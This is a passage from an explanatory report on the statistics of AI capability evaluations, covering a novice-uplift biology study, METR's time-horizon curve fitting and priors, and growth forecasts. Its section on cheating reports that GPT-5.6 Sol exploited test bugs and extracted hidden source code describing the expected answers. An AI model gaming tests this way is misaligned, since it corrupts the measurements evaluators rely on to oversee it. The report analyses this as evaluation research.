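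*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference in work done on paper and on computers. Novices worked on difficult biology questions and coding problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to AI systems were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

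On a log scale, that estimate is 5.8 standard errors from no effect. With a normal prior centred on zero for the log ratio, BF10 is about 380,000 if the prior's standard deviation is 0.5, 2.1 million if it is 2, and 550,000 if it is 10. These values differ by a factor of almost six, but nobody would draw different conclusions from them. A significance test would also reject the null easily, and the interval excludes any ratio below 2. The Bayes factor would favour no effect only if the prior standard deviation were more than 5 million on the log scale.

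The way Zhang and colleagues collected their data is reason for caution. Ten participants without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 with science backgrounds each worked under one condition. Participants knew which condition they were in, and a few found some of the benchmark questions online. Every Bayes factor above uses the published interval without adjustment, so a bias in the study would affect them all.

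The two studies measured different abilities, so they don't contradict each other. Answering a question about a procedure doesn't require carrying it out by hand. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI system. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the AI systems working alone often did better than the novices using them, so even on written tasks the participants weren't getting the most out of the systems. Both studies used AI systems from around mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

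## Estimating capability from a curve fitted to a small task suite

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research organisation in Berkeley, combines an AI system's results on about 230 tasks, mostly in software, into one number called the **time horizon**. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, in human expert time, at which a fitted curve predicts success with a given reliability. A 50% horizon of four hours therefore means even odds of success on a task that takes an expert four hours. It doesn't mean that the AI system can work alone for that long. METR's method is frequentist and its definition mentions no prior, but until March 2026 its published horizons depended on one anyway. (Figures in this section without a named source are original calculations.)

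### The curve and the horizon

The tasks take people anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. They fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, with between 1 and 20 tasks in each. An AI system usually makes eight attempts at each task, and each attempt passes or fails. In a note of March 2026, METR gives the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

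This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of the task length. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off, because each doubling of the task length divides the odds of success by 2^β. Solving for t gives the length at which the success rate is p:

p-horizon = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β).

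METR fits h and β separately for each AI system, by maximising the weighted log-likelihood

Σ w × [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)].

The sum runs over tasks, and S is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded. Repeated attempts aren't new tasks, so eight attempts at one task count as one observation. Each task's weight w is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a lone task.

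For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the fit gives a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes and a slope of about 0.6. The curve predicts a success rate of 98% on one-minute tasks, 81% on one-hour tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the curve's predictions below 37% are extrapolations.

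### A penalty that acted as a prior

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code maximised a different quantity:

C × (log-likelihood) − β², with C = 10.

Subtracting a penalty like β² is called regularisation, and it pulls the curve's slope towards zero. METR says including the penalty was a mistake, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI systems by up to 20%.

The penalty is equivalent to a prior on the slope:

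1. Dividing the whole expression by C doesn't move its maximum, so the fit maximises the log-likelihood minus β²/C.
2. By Bayes' theorem, the logarithm of a posterior is the log-likelihood plus the logarithm of the prior, apart from a constant.
3. A normal prior on β with mean zero and variance v has the logarithm −β²/(2v), again apart from a constant.
4. The two expressions match when v = C/2, which is 5 here.

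The old fit therefore found the peak of a posterior with a normal prior on the slope and a flat prior on h. Nobody would have chosen this prior deliberately. Its most probable slope is zero, which would make a 20-hour task as easy as a one-second task, and half its probability is on negative slopes, which would make longer tasks easier.

C alone doesn't show how strong a penalty is. With a variance of 5, the prior has a standard deviation of 2.2, which is wide compared with a slope of 0.6. Under the formula as printed, the penalty would have little effect. The weights add up to more than 100, and a rough calculation for tasks spread evenly in log length suggests that the penalty would change Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by only about 1%. But METR states the log-likelihood only up to a constant of proportionality, and a change of up to 20% suggests that the code scaled the log-likelihood down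 a lot, which makes the prior stronger relative to the data.

The direction of the error depended on how capable the AI system was. The fitted curve has to match the system's weighted average success rate with or without the penalty, so making it shallower rotates it around a point among the data. If a strong system's curve rotates around a 70% success rate on three-hour tasks, reducing the slope from 0.6 to 0.5 raises its 50% horizon from 12.3 to 16.3 hours and lowers its 80% horizon from 73 to 61 minutes. A weak system's curve rotates around a point below 50%, so both horizons fall. METR found this pattern when it compared fits with and without the penalty, and the 50% horizons of systems in between changed less.

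Few tasks lay beyond the 50% point of the strongest AI systems to constrain their fitted curves, so the prior had more influence on those curves. METR has left the penalty in its code but raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. Such a diffuse prior is safe here because METR is estimating a horizon, not computing a Bayes factor.

### Other reasonable curves

Even without the penalty, the estimate still depended on the analyst's choices. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems sometimes fail them. These failures sharply lower the log-likelihood, so the fitted curve is shallower than it would be without them.

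METR shows how large this effect can be by altering Claude Opus 4.6's results so that every attempt at a task under 15 minutes succeeded. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon drops from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubles, to over two hours. Failures on short tasks had therefore raised the estimated 50% horizon by about three hours.

METR tried several alternatives, including curves with thicker tails, a 99.5% ceiling on success, least-squares fitting and smooth curves with no set formula. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable methods, and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon.

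METR compared these methods by cross-validation, leaving out one whole family of tasks at a time because tasks within a family can be very similar. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI system gave the best predictions. METR had first tried pulling each system's slope towards the average, and the predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, up to the limit where all the systems share one slope.

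In Bayesian terms, a common slope is a prior centred on the average slope with zero variance. This is complete pooling, like setting τ to zero in the hierarchical model of the laboratory trial. The evidence therefore supports a much stronger prior on the slope than the one METR removed, but with a sensible centre. Under that prior, Claude Opus 4.6 would have a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes. Estimating every slope separately avoids the prior but adds noise, which made predictions worse.

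Cross-validation gives only limited guidance about the horizon. Several other curves, including most of the logistic ones, had similar scores to each other. The scores also average over the whole suite, but the dispute about Claude Opus 4.6 concerns tasks of around ten hours, and the suite has few of those.

### Which tasks, and how long they really take

The table shows estimates of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from METR's note. The figure for a common slope is calculated from the note's other results.

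| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard logistic curve | 11 h 59 min |
| Common slope for all AI systems | About 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

About 15% of the tasks are public, so AI systems could have been trained on them. Leaving them out changes most systems' 50% horizons by 5–10%, but it cuts Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86–100% of attempts on four of them, compared with 0–50% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the successes are probably genuine. If so, the drop mostly shows how much a few long tasks can affect the estimate.

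The task lengths are uncertain too. When METR (2026) expanded the suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the lengths of the rest. In the March note, METR puts 80% of such estimates within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimates are likely to include many overestimates, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to be in that group. This inflates the horizons of AI systems near the top of the range.

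METR corrected for this noise by simulation. It added extra noise to the task lengths, refitted the curve to 200 altered data sets at each noise level, and measured how the horizon changed. It then extended this trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise. The correction lowers Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, but METR can't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. The method's main assumption is that the trend continues into a region where there are no data to test it.

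METR nonetheless considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these analysis choices. It calculates confidence intervals by resampling task families, then tasks within families, then attempts. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The ends of this interval differ by a factor of 13, while the estimates from different curves differ by a factor of 1.5, and none of the estimates in the table falls clearly outside the interval. Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty. When METR increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon.

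Resampling shows how the horizon might change with other tasks of the same kinds, but not with different kinds of task. An earlier METR note, by a main author on the original study, says that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The note also warns against treating the 80% horizon as a separate measurement. The curve has only two parameters, so an AI system that improves on tasks it usually fails can end up with a *lower* 80% horizon. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, the number the rule of three requires for an upper bound of 1% on a failure rate.

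### Four growth curves with different forecasts

Many readers care more about how fast horizons are growing than about any one horizon. A reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2026, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a Bayesian model to the results of all the AI systems at once. The model adapts item response theory, which educational testers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the exam. Each AI system has an ability, and each task has a difficulty and a measure of how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time humans take, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

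The reanalysis then used four curves for how ability grows with release date. The table gives the mean forecast dates for 50% horizons of one month and 125 years. The author connects the 125-year horizon with AI Futures' forecast of automated coding.

| Growth of ability | One month | 125 years | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential growth in the horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
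| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never | None |

The leave-one-out scores of the four curves differed by at most about 6 points, so the author concluded that the data can't distinguish between them. The scores are close partly because the statistical model lets each AI system's ability depart from the growth curve, and the system's other results determine that ability quite well. The shape of the curve then hardly affects the prediction of a single left-out result. Leaving out the newest AI systems entirely would be a better test of forecasts, though with so few systems it might not distinguish between the curves either.

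The forecast therefore depends heavily on the prior on the shape of growth. Someone who thinks growth must eventually level off and someone who expects it to accelerate can both keep their views after seeing the data. When a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date was fitted, the posterior for that date barely moved from the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it.

The author let two coding assistants, Codex and Claude Code, choose the priors, and judged that the priors "appear reasonable enough". The post has no prior sensitivity analysis because, the author argues, there is plenty of data. That argument is fair for the abilities of individual AI systems, which many results help to determine. It is much weaker for the curvature of the trend, as the result for the infinite curve shows, and the forecasts beyond 2028 depend mostly on curvature.

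A METR staff member replied that METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and expected only a linear curve or a slightly accelerating power law to fit that longer record. The author added earlier results in an appendix and found that the four scores were still within about 3 points of each other. But the longer record had a visible bend that none of the smooth curves fit well. Tomas Korenblit, a data science student, later fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend, estimated to fall in early 2024. This curve received 64% of the stacking weight against a single line, although he says the two fit almost equally well. He also widened his prior on the errors in estimated task lengths, and reports that this made little difference.

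This sensitivity also affects published forecasts. According to METR's earlier note, changing a single parameter in AI Futures's model can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050. The parameter controls how the difficulty of each further doubling changes, and there is little data to estimate it from.

### Two Bayesian answers for the 80% horizon

The reanalysis also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. An 80% horizon can describe a task of average difficulty for its length or a randomly chosen task of that length. The second is shorter, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. The author thought METR was calculating the first, but anyone planning to use an AI system needs the second.

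A METR staff member disagreed. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, including the unusually hard ones, so the slope already reflects much of the variation in difficulty. For the most recent AI system in the original post, the staff member compared METR's estimate of 42 minutes with about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 5 minutes for a random task. The author withdrew the claim that METR had calculated the figure for a task of average difficulty, but didn't accept that it had calculated the figure for a random task.

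Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, had built his own Bayesian model and also calculated success on a random task. His 80% horizons for recent AI systems were about twice METR's, while the reanalysis had produced about an eighth of METR's figure. Barry suspected that the reanalysis had treated errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. His own model handled timed and untimed tasks separately and used only the timed ones to calculate horizons. If he is right, most of the disagreement comes from a decision about how to treat measurement error, and varying the width of the priors wouldn't have revealed this.

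The relationship between task length and difficulty is also in doubt. The reanalysis found little curvature in it and kept a straight line. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) replaced the line with a flexible curve, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On this curve, going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's horizons also did better in cross-validation. If the finding is right, part of any rapid growth in horizons between 2 and 30 minutes came from the choice of scale.

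### When the AI system cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public AI system it had run with its standard agent software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts.

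| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

To measure capability, METR would need to know how GPT-5.6 Sol would have performed if it had attempted the tasks honestly. Counting cheating as failure assumes that it would have failed every time, and counting it as success assumes that it would have succeeded every time. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The first and last rows aren't guaranteed limits, because turning failures on short tasks into successes can lower a 50% horizon, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6.

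METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is an informal use of prior information. It seems sensible when the results are compatible with anything from 5 hours to several years of work, but someone who interpreted the trend differently could reach another conclusion. METR didn't quantify how much it relied on the trend.

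### Longer and less tidy tasks

METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to the suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but AI systems did worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for automating AI research are also getting harder to measure.

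Longer tasks should make the strongest AI systems' horizons depend less on the curve's shape, provided METR knows how long the tasks take people. Open-ended tasks are harder to fit into the same formula, which requires each attempt to be marked as a pass or a fail. In one open-ended task, AI systems designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. A success rate of zero only puts an upper limit on the horizon for such work, and that limit depends on the slope the analyst assumes.
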